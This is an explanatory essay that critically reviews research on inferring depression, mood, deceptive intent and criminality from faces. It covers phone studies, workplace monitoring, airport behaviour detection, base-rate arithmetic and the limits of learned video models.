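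OpenFace gives 3D landmarks as positions relative to the camera, so they also reflect how far away and at what angle the person is holding the phone. Someone lying in bed holds it differently from someone at a desk. When Nepal and colleagues used another model to describe the photos, it classified 96% of them as taken from a low angle and listed pillows among the objects in the background. The landmark model relied heavily on points along the left cheek and on the right side of the eyes and lips. The researchers suggest that the right side of the face was more visible because most people hold a phone in their right hand. Most photos showed only part of the face, which they think may also explain why action units did badly.

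A health app might not need its information to come from the face. If people lie down more when they are depressed, the angle of the phone is a useful clue. But the angle reflects posture, so it would give a false signal for a nurse who reads her messages in bed after a night shift. Researchers could find out how much the face itself contributes by removing the head's position, distance and rotation from the landmarks and retraining the model.

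### Where the 75% came from

Dartmouth's announcement of the study, *Phone App Uses AI to Detect Depression From Facial Cues* (2024), gives the app's accuracy as 75%. The Medical Republic's *Smile! You're on Candid Depression Camera* pointed out that this figure does not appear in the paper. The paper's only 0.75s measure agreement between two people who named the main colour of the photos and counted the people in them. If the 75% is ordinary accuracy, it is eight percentage points better than always answering "depressed". Andrew Campbell, one of the researchers, says in the announcement that a viable sensor would need 90% accuracy.

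The announcement also describes the app as detecting depression "before the user even knows something is wrong". The study could not have shown this. Its labels were the users' own answers, so the models were trained to predict symptoms that people had already noticed and reported. Every participant also had a diagnosis from the start, so there were no healthy people in whom the app could have detected the onset of depression.

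### More pictures, fewer labels

In *FacePsy*, Islam and Bae (2024) sampled the face more often. Their app took pictures for ten seconds whenever people unlocked their phones or opened one of 35 other apps. It converted the pictures into landmarks, action units, head angles and the probability of a smile, then deleted them. Over four weeks, 25 participants provided 544 usable days of data.

The participants provided far fewer labels. They filled in a depression questionnaire at the start, after two weeks and at the end. The researchers called a two-week period depressive if the participant scored at least 5 out of 27, the threshold for mild symptoms, at both its start and its end. Every day in a period therefore has the same label, however the participant felt that day, and the 544 days share only 44 labels.

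The best model was right 51% of the time on people who weren't in its training data. About a third of the days were depressive, so a program that never reported depression would have been right about 67% of the time. The model did better on AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen depressive day gets a higher score than a randomly chosen other day. Its AUROC was 0.67, where guessing gives 0.5. The 0.67 may be inflated, because Islam and Bae chose the model's 27 inputs by their correlation with depression, apparently across the whole dataset, including the test participants. A model that used all 1,280 inputs had an AUROC of 0.40, and one that used only action units had an AUROC of 0.45.

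The paper's headline AUROC of 0.81 comes from a model that had also trained on earlier days from the same participants. No participant had more than two labels, so after the first day, a program that repeated the previous day's label would be wrong at most once per person. The model could therefore score well by recognizing participants and repeating their earlier labels, without detecting any change in mood. The AUROC rose from 0.62 with one day of data to 0.71 with seven, but either averaging out noise or having more chances to recognize the participant would produce such a rise.

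The strongest single predictor was the openness of the right eye, added up over all the pictures from one morning. This total was nearly three times as large in depressive periods, as was the morning total for smiling. Wider eyes alone can't explain a difference that large. Each total grows with every picture, so these measures may mainly reflect how often people picked up their phones before noon.

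Average smile probability was also higher in depressive periods. Islam and Bae suggest that some participants may have smiled to hide their depression. Yet AU 12, the main movement in a smile, was weaker on depressive mornings. The study had only 25 participants and its two detectors gave conflicting results, so any conclusion about smiling would be unwise.

### Comparing people with themselves

In 2025, Hidalgo Julia, Lewis and colleagues, in *Identifying Vocal and Facial Biomarkers of Depression in Large-Scale Remote Recordings*, separated the two kinds of difference in a much larger group. They asked people with depressive symptoms to describe a recent emotional experience on video for 90 seconds and to fill in the PHQ-8, up to six times over about four months. To study smiling and other facial movements, they analysed 905 people who had at least three recordings, using a model that, in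 simplified form, is

score = a + B × (the person's average smiling) + W × (today's smiling − that average) + c × time

B measures how people who smile a lot differ from people who don't, and W measures what happens when one person smiles more than usual. Both were negative, meaning that people who smiled more were less depressed on average, and the same person tended to be less depressed on days with more smiling. So the face carries some information about changes within a person. That information may be indirect, though, because participants could choose to describe a pleasant or an unpleasant experience, and people smile more when they tell happy stories.

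The researchers also tested how accurately they could predict the questionnaire score, which here runs from 0 to 24:

| What the prediction used | Average error |
|---|---|
| The average score of the whole group | 3.79 |
| Face, voice and words, but no personal baseline | 3.63 |
| The person's own average score | 2.47 |
| A personal baseline and the face | 2.45 |
| A personal baseline and the voice | 2.44 |
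| A personal baseline and the words | 2.44 |
| A personal baseline and all three | 2.43 |

Knowing someone's usual score reduced the error by 1.32 points, and adding data from the face reduced it by another 0.02. Some of that 0.02 may not come from the face, because the models that use a personal baseline also pull it towards the group average when they have only a few questionnaires from someone, which usually improves predictions by itself. The gain looks larger when measured by the share of variation in the scores that the predictions explained, which rose from 49% with the person's average alone to 54% with all three sources. A defender of mood detection could also argue that 90 seconds of video once a week is a small sample, and that a camera running all day might do better.

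Accuracies are much higher when a model classifies videos of different people and can use what they say. On a collection of video blogs, *DepressionAgent* (2026) reports 89.6% accuracy from the words alone and 92.4% from words, sound and video together. Sound alone and video alone did markedly worse. The paper attributes the usefulness of the words partly to what speakers report about themselves, which a system watching a silent employee would not have.

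### Mood monitoring at work

An executive at WeWork, which rents out shared offices, once suggested using cameras to track the moods of the people in them. According to The Irish Times' *Workplace mood monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026), the prototype gave even an uncomfortable smile a high score. WeWork never carried out the plan, but other companies now sell similar tools. Tech Brew's *Workplace surveillance gets an emotional upgrade* describes MorphCast, an app that analyses people's emotions in real time during meetings and has a Zoom extension. Imentiv AI, a start-up, offers to read job candidates' emotions from their faces and voices.

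A job interview is about the worst setting for inferring a mood, because the employer has a single sample, taken on an unusual day, and doesn't know what the candidate normally looks like. Regular meetings provide repeated samples of the same people. If a team's membership, cameras and work stay much the same, the biases in each member's readings will largely cancel when a manager compares this month's average with last month's. A difference might then reflect a real change in how the team looks. To learn whether the team's mood has changed, the company would have to ask them how they feel. It should also check whether the software predicts their answers better than each person's previous answers do, since the improvement was 0.02 points for the faces of people with depression.

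Patent applications make bolder claims. Boyd and Andalibi (2023), in *Automated Emotion Recognition in the Workplace*, read 86 US applications, 16 of them from IBM, for systems that could monitor workers or job candidates. Their search terms included "mood detection". Many applications claimed to reveal people's true internal states, including states they meant to hide, and treated the software's estimates as fact. The proposed uses included hiring, firing and calling the police. One application suggested that an employer could use records of tiredness, stress and "negative attitude to work" when deciding whom to lay off. Most applications gave little or no detail about their training data, so a reader can't tell whether the labels recorded moods or momentary appearances.

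Most patents never become products, as The Irish Times points out. Several of the newer patents don't use the face. Amazon and Nvidia have filed patents for inferring emotions from voices or other sound. 404 Media's *Meta Patents AI Device That Tracks Your Emotions* (2026) describes a wearable device that would record the user's voice and surroundings all day to analyse their mood. According to eWeek's *Meta Patent Describes AI Wearable That Could Track Emotions* (2026), it would build an emotional profile over time, so in principle it could compare users' moods with their own earlier ones. Meta says that a patent filing is not evidence of a planned product. The device is for consumers, but an American employer could probably use something like it, since the United States has no equivalent of the European Union's ban on most emotion recognition at work.

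A Microsoft filing for online meetings addresses the problem of people whose resting faces look unhappy. According to The Daily Upside's *Microsoft may use emotion detection for richer work meetings*, someone who naturally frowns could tell the software to treat that face as "neutral", and could choose not to show negative emotions at all. This works well for an animated character, because users can decide how they want to appear. But if an employer used the software to score workers' moods, the same controls would let workers choose their own scores.

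## From a face to an intention

Unlike an employer who monitors moods, a border agency wants to know what people are going to do. Some researchers try to predict a person's next action in a situation they already understand, such as whether a card player will fold. Security agencies hope to expose a hidden plan or lie. A few engineers have even tried to tell from an ordinary identity photo whether someone is a criminal. All of these efforts use a camera, but they rest on different claims, any one of which could be true while the others are false.

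### Faces as signals to other people

In the early 1990s the American psychologist Alan Fridlund proposed that people use their faces to influence one another, not to display emotions. He called this the behavioural ecology view, after the biologists whose work on animals inspired it. They had found that animals adjust their displays to the situation, and argued that an animal that kept revealing its state to its own disadvantage would not survive long. On Fridlund's account, a human face shows what the person is ready to do, depending on what the other person does. A man who scowls at a stranger reaching for his seat is warning that he will object if the stranger sits down, whether or not he is angry.

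Patterson, Fridlund and Crivelli (2023), in *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication*, set this reading of common facial configurations beside that of basic emotion theory:

| Configuration | Basic emotion theory | Behavioural ecology view |
|---|---|---|
| Smile | Happiness | Invites play or friendly contact |
| Pout | Sadness | Asks for help, protection or reassurance |
| Scowl | Anger | Presses the other person to give way |
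| Gasp | Fear | Wards off an attack by signalling submission or retreat |
| Wrinkled nose | Disgust | Rejects the way the encounter is going |
| Neutral face | No emotion, or a suppressed one | Leads the encounter nowhere in particular |

They add that how people use their faces depends on who they are, their history and the setting, so a programmer could not simply replace the emotion words in a lookup table with motives.

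The theory gives the best reason to look for intentions in faces, but it also gives reason to doubt that a face will reveal a fight or a theft in advance. A warning is conditional. If the scowl works, the stranger finds another seat and there is no quarrel, so a scowl could be an honest signal and still predict fights poorly. People also signal their intentions when doing so benefits them. The man wants the stranger to know that he will object, whereas someone who plans to steal the stranger's bag has good reason to hide it.

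One difficulty for the theory is that people also make faces when they are alone, with nobody to influence. Patterson and colleagues reply that people who are alone often imagine they are interacting with someone, as when they swear at a computer or rehearse a speech. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because a supporter can suggest an imaginary audience for almost any face.

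*Macaques can predict social outcomes from facial expressions* reports an experiment with three displays by unfamiliar animals: bared teeth (often a friendly gesture in their species), an open-mouthed threat and a scream. As the title indicates, macaques could use such displays to anticipate how an encounter would turn out. But the meaning of a display can differ between species. According to *Teeth Baring as a Model to Understand Complex Facial Signals in a Tolerant Macaque Species*, silently bared teeth signal submission in most monkeys and apes, but mainly friendly intentions in bonobos, humans and the macaques of Sulawesi.

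### A threat in the Trobriand Islands

Human groups also differ in how they read a threat. In *The fear gasping face as a threat display in a Melanesian society*, Crivelli, Russell and colleagues (2016) showed photographs of six posed faces to 72 adolescents in the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea. They asked half of them to point to the person who felt a particular emotion, and the other half to point to the person who was communicating a particular motive, such as a threat or an invitation. Participants could also answer that none of the faces fitted.

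Western observers usually see fear and submission in the gasping face, with its wide eyes and open mouth. When the researchers asked the Trobrianders to pick the person making a threat, 69% chose the gasping face and only 6% chose the scowl. When they asked for the angry person, 56% chose the gasping face and 6% chose the scowl.

The researchers had not expected this, so they ran a second study with a different method. They told a short story to 58 Trobriand and 58 Spanish adolescents, who then chose from four faces the one belonging to the person about to attack. Guessing would give 25%. Among the Trobrianders, 78% picked the gasp and 16% the scowl. The Spaniards' most common choice was the scowl, at 47%. A threat detector that relied on the scowl would therefore disagree with most of the Trobrianders.

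The Trobrianders judged still photographs of Western faces, which does not establish what they do with their own faces before they attack someone. For evidence of how people use such faces, Crivelli and colleagues cite other researchers' observations of real confrontations in several small-scale societies, where people used similar faces as threats, and the faces that Maori performers make in the haka. The Trobrianders also did not read the gasp only as a threat, since 39% chose it when asked for the frightened person. Suttie (2017) reports that the psychologist Disa Sauter has questioned how consistent Crivelli's findings are.

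The experiment also supports the behavioural ecology view less than the result for the gasp suggests. Participants matched the smile, the pout and the gasp to the predicted emotion more often than to the predicted motive. They matched only the wrinkled nose more often to the motive, rejection, than to the emotion, disgust. Trobrianders seem to read both emotions and motives in faces, and to disagree with Western observers about some of each.

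### Predicting the next move

Prediction is easiest when a person has only a few options, each of them is common, and the outcome is known within seconds. In a hypothetical bargaining game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. Of 100 players who receive an offer, 40 refuse. Twenty of those 40 scowl first, as do six of the 60 who accept. A program that predicts a refusal whenever it detects a scowl would therefore be right 20 times out of 26, or 77% of the time. It would miss half the refusals, but it could still be useful to someone studying the game.

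These numbers are invented, but they show why predicting an action can be easier than naming an emotion. The program can make its prediction without determining whether the scowling player is angry, disappointed or bluffing. Its designers can also check every prediction against what the player did, so they don't need independent evidence of what the player felt.

This success would not extend to many other situations. In another game, players might scowl before accepting an offer, and players who learned that scowling revealed their decisions could stop doing it. A driver's lane change is easier to predict because checking the mirror is part of changing lanes safely, and a safe driver has no reason to hide it. A smuggler at a checkpoint has a reason to hide any sign of what they intend, and the officers may never learn whether they were right about the people they let through.

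### Microexpressions and a staged theft

Believers in lie detection reply that hidden feelings leak onto the face as microexpressions, expressions too brief for most people to notice. The idea goes back more than half a century, to researchers who watched films of psychotherapy sessions. They noticed that a patient's face would sometimes change from a smile to a grimace and back within three to five frames, or about an eighth to a fifth of a second. Ekman and Friesen later made these expressions famous as clues to deception. Microexpressions are usually defined as lasting between 1/25 and 1/5 of a second.

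Experimenters took decades to test the idea properly, and the first results gave it little support. *Microexpressions Differentiate Truths From Lies About Future Malicious Intent* (Matsumoto and Hwang, 2018) reviews them. In one experiment, people reacted to emotional pictures with genuine or faked expressions. Only about 22% of them showed any microexpressions, and microexpressions made up only 2% of all the expressions. Other researchers studied people who had appealed on television for the return of a missing relative. Half were later convicted of killing the relative, but microexpressions were rare and about equally common in the killers and the innocent.

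Matsumoto and Hwang suspected that the definition was too narrow, because nobody had established those durations by measuring the expressions of people who were hiding something. They decided to count any expression shorter than about half a second as a microexpression, because ordinary spontaneous expressions last at least that long.

The researchers recruited 77 people, 41 European Americans and 36 Chinese immigrants. They randomly assigned 40 to steal a $100 cheque and lie about it, and 37 to look at the cheque but leave it alone. Before reaching the cheque, everyone had to pass a mock security checkpoint, where a uniformed interviewer asked seven questions in about two minutes. Participants could earn more money and leave early if every interviewer believed them. If any interviewer did not, the participant earned only the basic $20 and had to spend another hour filling in a questionnaire.

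Two experts in facial coding, who did not know who was lying, used EMFACS to record expressions and their durations. The analysis covered the answers to three questions on which the would-be thieves had to lie. Because each emotion appeared so rarely, the researchers combined anger, contempt, disgust, fear and sadness into one category of negative expressions. They then treated anyone who showed at least one negative expression as a liar. The percentages they report for the 76 people in this analysis correspond to these numbers:

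| Duration of the negative expression | Liars who showed one (of 40) | Truth-tellers who showed one (of 36) | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 to 0.20 seconds | 1 | 0 | 49% |
| Up to 0.40 seconds | 12 | 0 | 63% |
| Up to 0.50 seconds | 19 | 3 | 68% |
| Under 1 second | 33 | 10 | 78% |
| 1 to 6 seconds | 15 | 7 | 58% |
| Any length up to 6 seconds | 36 | 15 | 75% |

Calling everyone a liar would have been right 53% of the time, so the rows with higher accuracy contain real information about who was lying. The liars also showed more negative expressions on these questions than on the others, while the truth-tellers' expressions did not change significantly.

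But the results do not support microexpressions as Ekman described them. Only one liar showed a microexpression in the classic range. The most accurate row includes expressions of up to a second, many of which are at least as long as an ordinary expression. Matsumoto and Hwang found that one-second limit in the same data they used to measure its accuracy, and they did not test it on new people. With only 76 people, the 78% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. The researchers call for a larger study with the hypotheses and analyses fixed in advance, and they warn that combining the emotions may have inflated the differences. Their affiliations include Humintell, which sells training in reading expressions.

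The experiment may also have made the innocent too comfortable. Liars reported more guilt and fear at the end than at the start, while truth-tellers reported less. The truth-tellers knew they had done nothing wrong and that the worst penalty was an hour of boredom. A real traveller worried about missing a flight, or searched five times this year because of his name, might well look unhappy when someone in uniform asks what he is planning.

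Later assessments have been unfavourable. Patterson and colleagues conclude that microexpressions are infrequent and easily lead to both missed liars and false accusations. They cite a controlled test of a well-known training programme, in which trained participants detected lies slightly less accurately than chance. The test does not directly contradict Matsumoto and Hwang, because it studied trainees rather than expert coders, but airports have to rely on trainees. Patterson and colleagues also suggest that microexpressions may reflect conflicting aims rather than deception. A father telling off a child for raiding the biscuit tin may glare and then briefly smile, because he disapproves of the theft but admires the cunning.

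### Behaviour detection at airports

The United States had put the theory into practice long before this experiment. In 2006 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) introduced Screening of Passengers by Observational Techniques (SPOT). About 3,000 officers at 176 airports watched passengers for signs on a 92-item checklist. The items Patterson and colleagues list include exaggerated yawning, rapid blinking, throat clearing, whistling on the way to the checkpoint and, in men, a face left pale by a recent shave. Many of these can have innocent causes, such as tiredness or shaving for a formal event.

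Patterson and colleagues summarize a review of the evidence behind SPOT by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Across 400 studies covered by a separate review, people were about 54% accurate at detecting deception from behaviour, compared with 50% for guessing. Of the 178 sources the TSA offered in support of its checklist, only three were original research that supported any of the items, and those three supported only some. The programme cost an estimated $1.5 billion between 2007 and 2015.

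Higher stakes frighten innocent people as well as terrorists, especially innocent people who expect officers to suspect them. This weakens one argument a defender of SPOT could make, that most laboratory lies are trivial, whereas a terrorist has a great deal to hide and should be more nervous. Nervousness has also turned out to be a weak guide to lying. Patterson and colleagues describe an earlier meta-analysis of 120 sets of data, in which 50 possible signs of deception had been studied often enough to assess. Only 14 differed significantly between liars and truth-tellers, most by a small amount. The best sign was how direct, relevant and personal the answers sounded, rather than any facial movement.

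The EU-funded iBorderCtrl project, which ran from 2016 to 2019, tried to automate border interviews. An animated border guard questioned travellers through a webcam while software looked for signs of lying in small movements of the face. In an early test by its developers, the software was roughly 75% accurate on about 30 participants. With so few people, chance alone could make that figure 15 percentage points too high or too low.

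### Ten plotters among a million travellers

Even if 75% were exactly right, it would be of little use at a border. Suppose that a million people pass through an airport and ten of them are planning an attack. The system correctly flags 75% of the plotters and correctly clears 75% of everyone else. As with the scowls in the station, the result depends on the base rate, which is now far lower:

p(plotter | flag) = (0.75 × 0.00001) ÷ (0.75 × 0.00001 + 0.25 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.00003

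Fewer than one in 33,000 flagged travellers is a plotter. The next table adds a system with the 54% accuracy that the GAO reported for human observers, assuming equal accuracy for plotters and innocent people.

| | 75% accurate | 54% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Plotters flagged, out of ten | 7 or 8 | 5 or 6 |
| Innocent travellers flagged | About 250,000 | About 460,000 |
| Chance that a flagged traveller is a plotter | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 85,000 |
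| Plotters in a random sample of the same size | 2 or 3 | 4 or 5 |

The last row contains the best argument for such a system. If the airport has enough staff to search 250,000 people, searching the people the 75% system flags will find three times as many plotters as searching at random. An agency might reasonably want that, provided the search is brief and nobody treats a flag as evidence of guilt. But at 54%, the advantage over random selection almost disappears. Random selection is also cheaper and does not single out people who look anxious.

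A second test would reduce the number of innocent people flagged from 250,000 to about 62,500 if its errors were independent of the first test's. But they probably wouldn't be, since a traveller who fails the first interview because he is afraid of flying will probably still be afraid in the second.

A stricter test that flags only negative expressions of 0.40 seconds or less is not an easy solution either. None of the 36 truth-tellers in the staged theft showed one, but with so few people, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 8%. At that rate, the airport would flag 80,000 innocent travellers. It would also miss about seven of the ten plotters, since only 12 of the 40 liars showed such an expression.

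For half of the flagged travellers to be plotters, the 75% system could flag at most one in about 130,000 innocent people. To show that it met that standard, its makers would have to test it on about 400,000 innocent people without a false alarm.

### Risk levels and motives in Beijing

Companies continue to sell the idea. At a police technology exhibition in Beijing in June 2026, Chinese firms said their equipment could help officers assess suspects' mental state, risk level and even "core motivation" (Zhang, 2026, *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states*). One exhibitor, the surveillance company Tiandy, showed a camera that takes about ten seconds to estimate the heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen of up to six people at once. The company recommends it for the waiting areas outside interrogation rooms.

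Tiandy says its results are more than 90% accurate, but this figure is for vital signs, which anyone can check with a blood-pressure cuff and a clip on the suspect's finger. No such instrument exists for motivation, and measuring a pulse accurately doesn't show that it can identify even an emotion. To validate a risk level, a company would have to record its predictions, keep them from the police and see which suspects went on to do harm. If officers see the predictions first, they will watch the suspects rated high-risk more closely and catch them more often, which will make the predictions seem accurate even if they aren't.

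The base rate is less of a problem in a police station than in an airport. If half of the suspects are guilty, and a test correctly classifies 75% of the guilty and 75% of the innocent, about three in four of the people it flags will be guilty. The fourth will be an innocent person facing an interrogator who has a test result that contradicts them. The 75% figure comes from small experiments with volunteers, not from any test of these products on suspects.

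### Criminality from a face at rest

The claim that a still face reveals a criminal is much older than the camera systems. In the 19th century, the Italian doctor Cesare Lombroso examined hundreds of criminals and concluded that they were born criminals, recognizable by their jaws, foreheads and ears. Criminologists abandoned his theories in the first half of the 20th century.

In 2016 two engineers, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, tested the idea with machine learning. They collected 1,856 identity photos of Chinese men aged 18 to 55, without beards or scars. Police sources supplied the photos of the 730 men labelled criminals, and a program gathered the other 1,126 from the internet. The researchers cropped the pictures to the face, aligned them and trained four kinds of classifier to separate the two groups. A neural network was right 89.5% of the time, compared with 61% for always answering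 "not a criminal". Classifiers that used only facial landmarks were right 79 to 84% of the time.

The researchers then looked for the measurements that differed most between the two groups. On scales from 0 to 1, the angle between lines from the tip of the nose to the two mouth corners averaged 0.30 for the criminals and 0.39 for the others. The curvature of the upper lip averaged 0.58 for the criminals and 0.49 for the others, and the distance between the inner corners of the eyes averaged 0.39 and 0.41.

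The scientific critique of emotion recognition does not settle whether this works, because Barrett and colleagues reviewed evidence about facial movements, while Wu and Zhang tried to measure faces at rest. Someone could believe that every emotion has its own expression and still think it absurd to infer criminality from the shape of a lip. Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020) take almost exactly this position in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*. They accept that particular facial configurations correspond to particular emotions, which Barrett and colleagues dispute, but argue that a criminality detector is impossible in principle.

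Their argument starts with the labels. Suppose a programmer has five photos of one man: before he ever thought of a crime, after he decided to commit one, after he committed it, while he was in prison and after his release. She has to choose which photos to label "criminal". To label all five, she must believe that he was born a criminal and that his face shows it. To apply the label only from the second photo onward, she must believe that forming a plan changed his face, and to apply it only from the fourth, that the conviction did. Another problem is that laws differ between states, so a man who smokes cannabis can become a criminal by crossing a border.

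Differences in expression between the two sets of photographs could explain the classifier's 89.5% accuracy more simply than a tendency to crime that shows in the face. A defender might take that accuracy as evidence of such a tendency even if the labels are imperfect. But Calling Bullshit's *Criminal machine learning* points out that people choose pictures for professional websites, though not for police files, to make a good impression. Smiling moves the mouth corners apart and straightens the upper lip, which would produce both of the differences that Wu and Zhang found around the mouth. In the six sample photos that they published, the criminals appear to be frowning and the others faintly smiling. The classifier may therefore have detected a facial movement rather than a trait of the men.

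In *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, Wu and Zhang (2016) answer that they had excluded obvious smiles, and that their Chinese students and colleagues saw only a more relaxed look, not smiles, in the average faces of the non-criminals. But a relaxed look would confound the result just as well, since a man posing for his law firm's website has reason to be more relaxed than one whose photo ends up with the police.

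The researchers had also checked whether the classifiers simply memorized the pictures. They had not, since accuracy fell to 48% when the labels were assigned at random. But shuffling the labels also mixes the two sources of photos, so this check cannot show whether the classifiers relied on the source. The researchers also added visual noise to hide any traces left by particular cameras. The landmark classifiers lost only two to six percentage points of accuracy, but that kind of noise does not remove a smile.

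Wu and Zhang concede that they had no information about the men's social class, and they expect that controlling for it would have lowered accuracy. They call their decision to treat a court conviction as the truth "a serious oversight". If judges are harsher towards certain faces, a classifier trained on convictions will learn which faces judges convict. They also oppose any practical use of their method. Using a Chinese crime rate of 0.36%, a detection rate of 89% and a false-alarm rate of 7%, they calculate that a man whom the classifier flags has a 4.39% chance of breaking the law. Even this low figure assumes that the classifier had learned something about crime.

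Bowyer and colleagues showed how easily a program can appear to recognize criminals from their faces without doing so. They mainly criticized a paper by Hashemi and Hall that reported an accuracy of 97%. All of its "criminals" came from one collection of printed police mugshots, digitized with a single model of camera, and all of its "non-criminals" came from five other collections. Police take mugshots on arrest, so some of the people in them may have done nothing wrong.

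To imitate this design, Bowyer and colleagues took 1,721 pictures from the same mugshot collection and 1,721 from a standard collection of faces from the web. They trained a simple classifier on 60% of the pictures, and it sorted the rest with 95.9% accuracy. Then they gave it 689 pictures from a third collection, of people with no known connection to crime, and it labelled 63% of them criminals. The classifier had learned to distinguish two collections of photographs, so its labels were meaningless for pictures from neither. Hashemi and Hall have since agreed to retract their paper.

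The same problem affects human judges. Scientific American's *Can We Read a Person's Character from Facial Images?* describes a study in which people guessed strangers' social class from dating-site photos. They were right about 57% of the time, but only 51.5% when the photos were taken under standardized conditions. Most of their small advantage over chance had come from the choice of photograph. A slight advantage may remain even with such controls. Bowyer and colleagues cite a 2018 Cornell study that used photos from a single source, in which people distinguished the convicted from the others slightly better than chance. Its author thought that something other than the face was probably responsible and warned against using the results in criminal justice.

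Bowyer and colleagues suggest a fairer test for anyone who still believes in a criminal face, using pairs of identical twins in which only one twin has a criminal record. Alternatively, a researcher could crop two similar faces from the same group photo, one of a person with a record and one of a person without, so that the camera, light and occasion are the same for both.

Researchers have continued to look for character in still faces. *The reanimation of pseudoscience and its ethical repercussions* (Birhane and Andrews, 2024) describes how deep learning has recently helped revive physiognomy, the old practice of judging character from appearance. *Business school professors trained an AI to judge workers' personalities* (Doctorow, 2025) criticizes a newer example, an attempt to infer workers' personalities from their faces. Such claims can also seem to succeed because people treat one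 another according to their looks. Chicago Booth's *Why reading faces is a dangerous game* reports that borrowers who look trustworthy are more likely to get a loan, and at a lower interest rate. A program that scored faces for trustworthiness could therefore predict who gets cheap credit even if its scores had no relation to who repays. If banks began to use the scores, those predictions would become more accurate.

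## Models that learn from the whole moving face

An engineer could accept that a scowl is a poor sign of anger but argue that her software does not look for scowls, because it was trained on many hours of video and found its own patterns in the skin, the timing and the small movements that no codebook lists. Georgiou and colleagues describe how learned models replaced handcrafted measurements over the past decade. Researchers first used networks that analyse still pictures, then networks that follow a face through time, and most recently models that combine images with language. Most of the evidence against emotion readers comes from experiments on a few prescribed expressions, and how strongly it applies to her software depends on which of the experiments' assumptions the software shares.

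### Which assumptions a learned model drops

Barrett's 2019 review concentrated on six emotion categories because researchers had studied those the most. The psychologist Alan Cowen argues in *Mapping the passions* (2019) that critics often mistake the failure of six prototype faces for a failure of facial expression in general. Experimenters may expect someone giving a speech to feel fear, for instance, but the speaker might be embarrassed instead and smile. The muscle movements in an embarrassed smile most closely match the prototype face for happiness. An experimenter who codes only the six faces would therefore record a frightened person who looked happy, and count this as evidence that faces and feelings don't match.

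A learned model can have as many outputs as its designers want, so it can drop the six categories. But Barrett and colleagues write that the evidence for the twenty or more other emotions under study comes from similar methods and is open to the same criticism. A designer who adds "embarrassment" still needs to know how often embarrassed people give the smile associated with it, and how often other people do.

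The assumption that a learned model drops most completely is that each emotion has a fixed facial configuration. According to Lisa Feldman Barrett's *Context Reconsidered* (2022), a face could make about 16 million combinations of movements if every facial muscle could move independently. Anatomy rules out most of them, but thousands remain, and a codebook that prescribes one or two per emotion ignores nearly all of these. A network can learn that twenty different configurations go with anger, but if ten of them are also common in people who are concentrating, it still can't reliably tell anger from concentration from those ten alone.

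A learned model also applies the same rule to everyone unless someone adapts it to the individual. A network trained on thousands of people treats a new person's tight lips the same way it treated tight lips in its training data.

A model that learns from the whole moving face only partly drops the last assumption, that context can be ignored. Barrett and colleagues count as context a person's culture, situation, learning history and bodily state, as well as what happened a moment ago. Video of a face captures what happened a moment ago only to the extent that it shows on the face. The network can detect that a grin followed a gasp, but not that the gasp was at a dog. Barrett gives the example of a photograph of Serena Williams with her eyes pinched shut and her mouth wide open, which looks like a scream of terror when cropped to the face. Williams had just beaten her sister Venus at the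 2008 US Open, and a longer video of her face would still not have shown the score.

A network trained on labels that record observers' judgements still predicts those judgements, however much of the face it uses. Georgiou and colleagues reserve the term "facial expression recognition" for recognizing the displayed expression, and use "facial affect recognition" for inferring the person's underlying state.

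### Better algorithms and better information

In their 2019 review, Barrett and colleagues warn that attempts to read internal states from facial movements alone are incomplete at best and may entirely lack validity, "no matter how sophisticated the computational algorithms". In apparent conflict with this warning, they also write that facial movements measured in a "high dimensional dynamic context" may turn out to be diagnostic. Critics of emotion readers and companies that sell them could therefore both quote the review in their favor.

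The two are compatible, because an algorithm and the information it works on limit accuracy in different ways. Write x for what the camera records and k for the person's state. The highest accuracy that any algorithm can reach is

best accuracy = Σₓ p(x) × maxₖ p(k | x)

The ideal algorithm picks the most likely state for each possible recording, and its accuracy is how often this guess is right. Suppose 100 still pictures show identical lowered brows, and half of the people are angry while the other half are concentrating. No algorithm can do better than 50% on these pictures.

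Suppose the camera had recorded video, and 40 of the 50 angry people lowered their brows suddenly, as did 10 of the 50 who were concentrating. An algorithm that labels sudden movements as anger and slow ones as concentration would classify 80 of the 100 people correctly. If sudden movements had been equally common in both groups, video would not have raised the limit on accuracy above 50%.

So a better algorithm can only get closer to the limit, while new information can raise it. Nobody has established how high the limit is for recognizing felt emotion from a whole moving face. The low rates in the production studies don't settle this, because most of those studies counted prescribed facial configurations. But engineers can't assume the limit is high either. Barrett and colleagues say only that richer measurements may be diagnostic, and the context they have in mind extends well beyond the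 face.

### What a video network uses

A grid of points most obviously omits skin. Furrows, shadows and changes of colour appear in the pixels, and a network can use them without anyone naming them first. Some of what it picks up won't be movement. *The Expressive Triad* describes a model trained on the structure, colour and texture of emotional expressions, then applied to neutral faces. A neutral face's resemblance to an emotional expression predicted people's impressions of it. A man with a permanent crease between his brows may therefore strike observers as irritable, and a network trained on their labels could learn to label him the same way.

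Timing can change the interpretation of a single frame. Cowen and Prasad (2021), in *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe*, point out that what looks like anger at one instant may turn out to be awe, surprise or confusion. Their network handles this with a long short-term memory (LSTM), a component that carries information from one frame to the next. In simplified form,

hₜ = f(xₜ, hₜ₋₁)

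where xₜ describes the face in the current frame and hₜ₋₁ is the network's summary of the frames before it. Two videos may contain an identical frame of a half-smile. In one the smile is growing as a friend comes through the door, and in the other it is fading after the friend has turned away. The summaries differ, so the outputs can differ as well. An engineer could also feed a sequence of landmark positions into an LSTM, so timing is an advantage over single frames rather than over landmarks.

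Learned models can represent blends, too, if their designers choose the right kind of output. Many classifiers turn their raw scores z into probabilities that must add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

With only two labels, amusement and embarrassment, raw scores of 2 and 2 give each a probability of 0.5. But so do scores of −2 and −2, which means that a strong blend and a face with hardly a trace of either produce the same output. Designers can avoid this by scoring each label separately:

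pₖ = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−zₖ))

Now the strong blend gets 0.88 for both labels and the nearly blank face gets 0.12 for both.

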